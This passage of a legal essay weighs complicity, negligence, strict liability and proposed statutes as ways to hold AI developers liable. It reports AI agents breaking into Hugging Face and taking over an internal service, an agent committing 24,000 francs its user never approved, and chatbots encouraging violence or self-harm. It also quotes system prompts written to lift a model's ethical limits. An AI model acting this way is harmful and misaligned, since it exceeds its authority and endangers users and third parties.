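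Developers have now had plain warnings about both kinds of help. On December 3, 2026, 21 state and local prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that the prosecutors linked AI chats to a mass shooting in Canada and to suicides in Florida and Texas, and said some chatbots had encouraged users to pull the trigger. They asked for a crisis mode that users cannot switch off by calling the conversation a role play, for human review of high-risk conversations about firearms, and for companies to refer serious threats to the police.

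After these letters, recipients cannot easily call such a crime unforeseeable. The letters are weaker evidence of aiding and abetting, because a developer cannot tell from a general warning about chatbots which user is planning a shooting. The pharmacy in *Direct Sales* also received a general warning, from the Bureau of Narcotics, but it had seen Tate's extraordinary orders as well.

If people reviewed conversations, the company would learn at least sometimes that a user was planning a crime. But a rule that bases liability on knowledge gives companies an incentive not to read conversations, just as it gives them an incentive not to test their systems.

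### The Shanghai companion chatbot

Prosecutors in Shanghai have won convictions against the two developers of Alien Chat, a companion chatbot, over text the chatbot generated. By the time police arrested them in April 2024, it had 116,000 registered users, and 24,000 subscribers had paid more than 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000).

The case rests on direct liability, not complicity, although the trade publication ComplexDiscovery titled its account *When AI Becomes Accomplice*. Prosecutors charged the developers with producing obscene material for profit under Article 363 of China's Criminal Law. They did not charge the users, so the court had no other offender whose crime the developers could have assisted. In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to 18 months.

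The evidence of the developers' intent came mainly from the system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before a user types anything. The developers had written that "explicit sexual content is allowed" and that the chatbot "can be unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". The court concluded that they had deliberately bypassed the underlying model's ethical limits. Investigators sampled 12,495 pieces of conversation from 150 paying users and classed 3,618, or 29%, as obscene. The developers' review system checked only the characters' background stories, not what the chatbot and its users wrote to each other.

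The developers appealed, saying the prompts were meant to make conversations livelier and meet users' emotional needs. One of their lawyers argued that the foreign models behind the chatbot tended to produce explicit replies anyway, and the defence asked for experiments to test whether the same prompts always led to pornography. By early 2026 the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court had postponed the hearing to wait for expert evidence on what caused the obscene replies and how far the prompts had influenced them.

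Those experiments bear on whether the explicit replies were emergent behaviour. If the underlying model would have produced them whatever the developers wrote in the prompts, the prompts did less to cause them. The prompts would still be good evidence of what the developers wanted, because few people give written permission for something they don't want.

Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, questioned whether developers should be punished as "helpers" when the users they helped face no charge. His objection would be strong against a complicity charge, which requires a principal, but the court treated the developers as producers themselves. Xu Hao, a Beijing lawyer, defended the court's approach, arguing that the platform was public even if each conversation seemed private.

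The court found that the Alien Chat developers intended the obscene content, and it relied on their own words to show this. ComplexDiscovery draws a broader lesson than the judgment supports, that developers who control prompts, training data and settings are responsible for the foreseeable results. The same evidence of intent might well satisfy the strict American test in *Cox*, since writing explicit permission into a paid service looks like tailoring the service to that use. The case offers little help to a prosecutor in Florida, because OpenAI's policies forbid, rather than permit, using its services for violence.

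### Treating the user and the AI system as partners

The court in Shanghai could trace the harm to instructions that the developers wrote. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) considers cases in which the user and the AI system bring about the harm together over many steps, and neither the user nor the developer chose every step. Yao proposes borrowing from tort law's rules on concerted action, which cover people who cause harm by acting together.

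Section 876 of the American Law Institute's second *Restatement of Torts* sets out these rules. A person can be liable for harm that another causes if the two had a common design, if he knowingly gave substantial help or encouragement to the other's breach of duty, or if he substantially helped bring about a wrongful result while breaching a duty of his own. Users often treat an AI system as a partner and relax their supervision, though Yao does not claim that the system can really share a plan with anyone. Records of the interaction can show a court who chose each step.

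The record tells the court which existing body of law to use:

- If the user controlled every step, the AI system was a tool, and ordinary product liability applies.
- If the user set a goal and the system chose how to reach it, the system resembles an independent contractor. The user is generally not responsible for harmful methods he neither controlled nor approved.
- If the system gave advice and the user carried it out, the court should ask, as in a malpractice case, whether the user ought to have checked the advice and whether the system hid its uncertainty.
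- If the system dropped the user's goal and pursued another, the user is not responsible, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a talk or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. The payment served his goal, but he had never approved that means of achieving it. Yao would consider whether the developer or deployer had built in a spending limit or a request for confirmation, and would reduce Heyneman's claim if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to pay.

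Yao also considers another scholar's suggestion that courts could treat AI systems' failures to follow human aims as foreseeable in general, even when nobody could have predicted the particular failure. Yao accepts that this could show that a developer owes a duty of care, but doubts that it can settle how to divide the fault between developer and user. That doubt is fair, because everyone involved with an AI agent in 2026 can foresee that it might do something unwanted, so foreseeability in this broad sense does not distinguish one defendant from another.

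None of Yao's four examples involves a user who sets out to commit a crime, and the scheme works less well there. A court applying it must find the point where the AI system departed from what the user authorised. On the known facts of the Florida shooting, ChatGPT's factual answers never did. A user who asks separate questions and decides what to do with the answers is using a tool. If ChatGPT had drawn up a whole plan of attack, the malpractice comparison would apply, but that body of law protects people who rely on bad advice, whereas the Tallahassee victims would be complaining that the advice helped the attacker.

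The scheme does fit cases where the AI encourages harm. One of Yao's examples, based on lawsuits against Character Technologies, is a companion chatbot that drifts into encouraging self-harm without the user asking. Yao would hold the developer strictly liable. The same reasoning could cover a chatbot that introduced the idea of violence to a user who had not raised it.

For the Florida victims, section 876 itself is more useful than Yao's categories. OpenAI had no common design with the shooter, and a claim of knowing assistance faces the same difficulty as in *Taamneh*. The remaining rule covers anyone who helps bring about a wrongful result while breaching a separate duty, even without knowing the other person's plan. But the victims would have to show that OpenAI owed them a duty, which it denies. If they can show that, they can sue for negligence directly and have little need to argue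 that the company was an accomplice.

Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. An AI system should get the user's confirmation before any high-risk step, show how uncertain its advice is, check regularly that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. The first three requirements protect a user from his own AI system, but a criminal would confirm every step. The records would also be useful in criminal cases, because they would show what a shooter asked, what the chatbot added unprompted and whether anyone at the company was alerted. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose records are missing, which would also make it riskier for a developer to keep no records as a way to avoid knowledge.

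## Would negligence, strict liability or a new offence work better?

People harmed by an AI system could claim that the developer was negligent, which is the most familiar alternative to complicity. Under strict liability, they would not have to show that the developer was careless. Legislators have also proposed new crimes for companies whose AI systems do harm. None of these rules requires a human principal, a target crime or an intention to help, so they avoid the problems that defeat complicity. They differ mostly in what the developer must have foreseen or should have foreseen.

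### Where negligence law considers foreseeability

In an American negligence case, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused an injury. She must also prove proximate cause, the close connection between the breach and the injury. Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that courts consider foreseeability when deciding duty, breach and proximate cause. Judges decide whether there was a duty, and juries usually decide the rest.

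Jurors decide whether the defendant breached the duty by weighing the likelihood and severity of the foreseeable injuries against the precautions available. They don't have to find that anyone could have foreseen the actual injury. Abungu borrows an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox, while the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because they took the same risks.

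Courts have disagreed about duty since *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928). A railway guard accidentally dislodged a package of fireworks, which fell and exploded, injuring Helen Palsgraf some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen an injury to her. A dissenting judge thought that everyone owes a general duty of care, and would have let the jury consider foreseeability as part of proximate cause. This matters because a judge who finds no duty can dismiss a claim before a jury hears it.

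Abungu imagines a hospital that lets an AI agent schedule operations. The agent moves a critically ill heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The family would say that scheduling errors are an obvious danger. The developer would say that no reasonable developer could have predicted this error, because it came from an interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and in some states that argument could end the case.

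### Is unpredictability the developer's choice?

Abungu thinks developers should not benefit from this argument, because they chose to build systems that they cannot predict. He borrows the idea of an abstraction choice from Selbst and two colleagues. An engineer who designs a coffee machine takes the water and beans as given, and AI developers similarly decide what to specify and what to leave open. They use enormous neural networks because these perform better than simpler models that people can inspect, such as small decision trees. They train by reward because they don't want to write a rule for every situation. On this view, a developer accepts opacity and unpredictability in return for performance.

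One objection is that surprising behaviour arises from the nature of such systems, regardless of what their designers leave out. Abungu replies that developers could design more carefully, and that ignoring known risks is a choice. He gives developers little credit for researching how models work, because he thinks they put performance first. He also rejects the defence that the whole industry builds models this way, since courts have often held that a common practice can still be careless. This would weaken OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has.

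Abungu's argument works better for training by reward than for opacity, because a developer can choose which behaviour to reward and how much freedom to give an agent. A small decision tree can be inspected, but it cannot write software or hold a conversation, so a developer that insisted on an inspectable model would have to give up the product. Developers could do that, but careful and careless ones alike have chosen not to, so the choice does not show which of them was negligent. It is a better reason for strict liability, which would make them all pay for the harm. Abungu accepts that many arguments for strict liability also apply here, and that the risks of these design choices cannot be separated from the benefits.

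His stronger point is that courts sometimes shift the burden of proof to a defendant whose conduct made the facts hard to prove. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, who could not tell whose shot had injured him. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would lose the case if it could not explain what its agent did.

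### Abungu's scheme

Abungu proposes keeping the existing law where it already favours injured people, broadening the test for duty where it does not, and leaving breach and proximate cause unchanged. His scheme applies only when an injured person sues the developer for a personal injury caused by an agent that carries out multi-step tasks with little or no supervision.

State courts currently treat duty in different ways:

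- In Oregon, courts effectively presume that the harm was foreseeable. Abungu would change nothing.
- In Iowa and Nebraska, courts presume a duty but can reject it for reasons of public policy. He would let them do so only in extraordinary cases, such as those involving serious national security concerns.
- In New York, judges examine the facts of each case, including the relationship between the parties. He would replace this with a rule that a developer can foresee any personal injury resulting from its agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction.

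Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended, so it includes specification gaming. Under the new rule, the patient's family would no longer have to show that anyone could have predicted this scheduling error. Instead, a jury would decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care in designing and testing the agent. Kentucky has already moved towards broader categories of harm, largely because its judges had been dismissing too many claims.

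One objection is that misuse, misalignment and malfunction cover nearly everything that can go wrong with an agent, so every injury becomes foreseeable. Abungu answers that a duty is not the same as liability, because the family must still prove carelessness and proximate cause. This is a good answer, but foreseeability then no longer excludes any personal injury claim at the duty stage. Removing foreseeability from that stage altogether, as Arizona and Wisconsin have done, would be simpler, though perhaps judges elsewhere would more readily accept a special rule for AI agents.

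The legal scholars Esper and Keating argue that liability for unforeseeable harm cannot make anyone more careful. Abungu finds this persuasive but incomplete. He thinks that wider liability could still encourage general caution, such as the use of more transparent models, and that injured people need access to a remedy.

Under the scheme, the developer can still make its main argument later in the case, because jurors can reject the family's claim under proximate cause if the death resulted from an unexpected chain of events. According to Abungu, the law professor Gabriel Weil would loosen the proximate cause test as well, and hold a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if nobody could have anticipated the specific harm. Maarten Herbosch similarly thinks that negligence law can handle AI with targeted refinements rather than an overhaul, if courts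 ask whether a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm.

The objection about broad categories is stronger against Weil, because proximate cause is the last point at which foreseeability can protect a defendant. If courts followed him, an agent's developer would be liable for almost any harm that the developer's carelessness caused. But the developer must still have done something wrong, and it would owe only damages.

 

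Proving that the developer did anything wrong is harder. The plaintiff normally has to name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. If nobody knows how to stop agents from gaming their objectives, a developer can follow the best available practice, harm people anyway and owe them nothing. The scheme's limit to personal injury would also exclude victims such as Hugging Face and the dental clinics that lost patient records.

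### Tigers and dogs

Under strict liability, the keeper of a tiger must pay damages if it mauls a visitor, however strong the cage was. American courts apply this rule to wild animals and to a few dangerous activities, such as blasting. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, reports that Weil would extend it to the development of frontier AI (the most capable models). Under that rule, every company whose agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 would owe damages, no matter how careful it had been.

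A dog's owner, by contrast, is strictly liable at common law only if he knew, or had reason to know, that the dog was unusually dangerous, although many states have stricter statutes. Under the tiger rule, an AI developer would be strictly liable for an agent's first incident, but under the dog rule it might escape strict liability until the next one. OpenAI would have had trouble avoiding strict liability even under the dog rule, because its agents had taken over an internal service days before they attacked Hugging Face. Both rules were made for physical harm, so a court would have to extend them to cover copied code or deleted records.

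Strict liability still depends partly on foreseeability. Under the third *Restatement of Torts*, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. A court would therefore consider foreseeability for the activity as a whole rather than for each incident. The harm must still come from the danger that justified strict liability, so a visitor who trips over a sleeping tiger would probably have to prove negligence.

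The main argument for strict liability is that it covers harm no known precaution would have prevented. Suppose an agent earns its developer $4 million a year and does $5 million of unavoidable damage to strangers. A developer liable only for negligence owes nothing and keeps selling the agent, although the damage exceeds its profit. Strict liability forces it to improve the agent, charge more or withdraw it. It also gives the developer a reason to look for undiscovered dangers, whereas negligence covers only those it should already have known about.

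Weil is particularly concerned with catastrophes. Ordinary damages cannot fully deter a company from risking a disaster that would bankrupt it, because the company can lose no more than it has. He therefore also supports punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, proposed strict liability for injuries to people who were not using the AI model.

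### The case for limiting liability

Slabe sympathises with Weil's proposal for civil cases but warns against strict criminal liability, which would convict careful and careless companies alike and so deter some of AI's many beneficial uses. Transporting nuclear waste serves only one purpose, so society loses little if liability deters some of it.

In the example above, customers who value the agent highly enough would pay another $1 million a year to cover the damage, so it would stay on the market. Liability for damages would deprive society of a worthwhile agent only if much of the agent's benefit goes to people who do not pay for it, for example through research that anyone can use. That may well be true of some AI systems, but it is as much a reason to subsidise them as to let their victims bear the cost.

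Strict liability also leaves open who should pay. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that responsibility may lie with the model's maker, the cloud provider, the business that customised the agent or the user who gave it a task. Foreseeability helps a court choose between them because they had different information. Without a foreseeability test, a legislature has to decide in advance which of them is liable.

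By contrast, OpenAI has supported Illinois SB 3444, a bill that would protect developers of models trained with more than $100 million of computing power from some lawsuits over "critical harms" (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026). These harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, property damage of at least $1 billion, and the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. To qualify, a developer must have published safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill was still a proposal in April 2026.

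OpenAI's spokesperson said the approach focused on the most serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Another OpenAI employee testified against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". The bill would stop applying if Congress passed an overlapping law.

A single national standard would have advantages, but the Illinois threshold has the odd effect of making claims harder to prove when the harm is greatest. A developer that had published its reports could still face an ordinary negligence claim if its model seriously injured 99 people, but if the model injured 100, the victims would have to prove recklessness or intent. They would therefore need evidence of what the developer actually foresaw.

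### Barring the excuse that the AI acted alone

California has taken a more limited step with AB 316, which added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code and which LASST cites in its suit against OpenAI. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

The section does not make anyone strictly liable. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The hospital agent's developer could not use the agent's independence as a defence, but it could argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen the agent's decision. These arguments rely on much of the same evidence, and courts will have to separate them. The statute will achieve little if judges let developers argue that harm was unforeseeable because the agent acted independently.

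Abungu's argument would be useful because a developer that deliberately gave an agent freedom to choose its methods should not be able to treat that freedom as a complete defence. AB 316 applies only to civil cases and imposes no penalty of its own, so prosecutors cannot use it to supply the missing principal offender in a complicity case.

### Bills in Congress

Several federal bills would expand civil liability. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people bring product liability claims under federal law when an AI system harms them (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*). Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which opposes the bill, quotes a provision that makes developers liable for a "failure to exercise reasonable care" that is a proximate cause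 of harm. Although the bill calls this product liability, such a claim would work much like negligence. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy want criminal penalties as well. On October 1, 2026, the day after the Senate hearing on the Hugging Face break-in, they announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that operators and developers of AI agents would face criminal and civil liability for hacking incidents.

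*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a US bill that would require different mental states for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of it. The bill would add these rules to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and let state attorneys general enforce them alongside the federal government. Murphy said that executives could go to prison.

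This is a foreseeability test for developers, but prosecutors could meet it easily, because they would have to show only that the developer should have known what its agent could do, not that the developer should have expected an attack. OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, so it could not dispute that point. The trial would be about its precautions, including the decision to resume testing two days after the agents took over an internal service. Most developers of advanced coding agents would be in a similar position, because an agent that can find and repair security flaws can often exploit them too.

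The bill would solve the problem of the missing principal, but it could revive Justice Wiener's complaint in *People v. Luparello*. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act was written mainly for people who break into computers on purpose. If a careless developer faced the same conviction and sentence as a deliberate hacker, the punishment would again exceed the fault. A separate offence with a lower maximum penalty would avoid this.

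Its prospects are uncertain. *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Hawley's support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Some experts Johnson interviewed preferred to rely on the Federal Trade Commission, which could treat unauthorised hacking by agents as an unfair or deceptive business practice and fine the developer without proving a crime.

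Hawley has had more success with a narrower bill, the GUARD Act, which would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves or others. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously in April 2026, according to his office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). As introduced, it applied to companies that knew of the risk or recklessly disregarded it, with fines of up to $100,000 per offence. By naming the harm in the statute, Congress would settle in advance how specifically a company must have foreseen it, a question judges in complicity cases have had to decide after the fact.

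Florida's attorney general has proposed a broader state law under which companies whose chatbots participate in crimes would face heavy fines, payments to victims and outside supervision of their compliance, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. If a chatbot counts as participating whenever a criminal finds its answers useful, a company could be punished for a crime it had no way to foresee. Requiring proof that the company knew of the danger, or failed to take reasonable precautions against it, would prevent that.

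### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Britain's Bribery Act 2010 offers another model. A company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company can prove it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The penalty is an unlimited fine. The company is guilty of failing to prevent the bribe, not of bribery itself, so prosecutors do not have to show that its directors knew or should have known about it.

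Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, bases his proposal on a newer version of this offence, which the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 created for fraud. Prosecutors must prove that someone associated with a large organisation committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty unless it shows that its precautions were probably reasonable.

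Neither British offence would cover emergent behaviour as it stands, because each requires a person to have committed the bribery or fraud. Slabe's proposed offence removes that requirement. Prosecutors would need to prove that an AI system caused harm above a statutory threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed it. Deployment would include internal use, so a company could not escape liability by arguing that its agents were only taking part in a test. It could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

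The law professor Mihailis Diamantis has proposed the simpler reform of treating an AI system as if it were the company's employee. Slabe objects that the company's guilt would then not depend on its safeguards. A court would also have to infer a guilty mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, and prosecutors would still have to match the system's behaviour to an existing crime.

Slabe describes the offence he proposes as essentially negligence with the burden of proof reversed. Prosecutors would not have to prove what the company foresaw or should have foreseen. Instead, the company would have to prove that it exercised due diligence. Foreseeability would still matter to this defence, because no company can reasonably be expected to guard against a danger that nobody could have anticipated. But a developer that had avoided testing, or kept no records of its tests, would find due diligence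 difficult to prove. This is a considerable advantage over a foresight test, under which a developer can benefit from not looking for dangers.

The reversed burden is also the proposal's most questionable feature. A company that took reasonable precautions might be convicted because it could not prove they were reasonable. American legislatures can make defendants prove a defence, but prosecutors must prove the elements of the crime beyond reasonable doubt. The law would therefore have to define the crime as causing the harm, without making carelessness an element. Such a law is easier to accept when the defendant is a company facing a fine than when it is an engineer facing prison.

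Slabe finds American precedents for holding people responsible without proof that they knew of an offence. The Supreme Court allowed senior officers to be convicted of violations by their companies' employees in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975). Officers could still defend themselves by showing that they were powerless to prevent the violation. Congress has also made it a crime for a bank to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, an offence to which TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024. Because that offence requires wilfulness, it is a weaker precedent for punishing carelessness.

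The harm threshold would also be hard to set. Slabe proposes the offence in response to the Hugging Face break-in, but says the damage there was contained. A high threshold would exclude warning incidents like this one, while a low one could criminalise an ordinary software fault. A legislature could deal with this by making unauthorised access to another organisation's computers sufficient, whatever the damage.

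Slabe would let courts order a company to withdraw a model, disable one of its capabilities or run a compliance programme under supervision, but he has not proposed a particular fine. Civil damages can compensate a victim, but in his view they do not publicly condemn what the company did. They also depend on someone suing, and Hugging Face chose to work with OpenAI to repair the damage rather than sue.

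### The rules compared

| Rule | What the developer must have foreseen | Whom it reaches | Compensation or blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A reasonable developer would have foreseen the general kind of harm and guarded against it | Careless developers. Abungu's changes would apply only to personal injury | Mainly compensation |
| Strict liability | Nothing about the incident, but the activity must be foreseeably dangerous | Careful and careless developers | Compensation |
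| California's AB 316 | Whatever the plaintiff's underlying claim requires | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system | Compensation |
| Illinois SB 3444 | For critical harms, the developer must have been at least reckless if it published the required reports | Developers of the most expensive models | Compensation, but only with proof of serious blame |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | The developer knew or should have known that its agent could hack | Developers without reasonable safeguards, and operators who knew of the danger | Both |
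| GUARD Act, as introduced | The company knew of the risk to minors or recklessly disregarded it | Companies that make or offer chatbots | Blame |
| Failure to prevent harm | Nothing that prosecutors must prove, but the company must show that it took reasonable precautions | Companies that develop and deploy an AI system | Blame |
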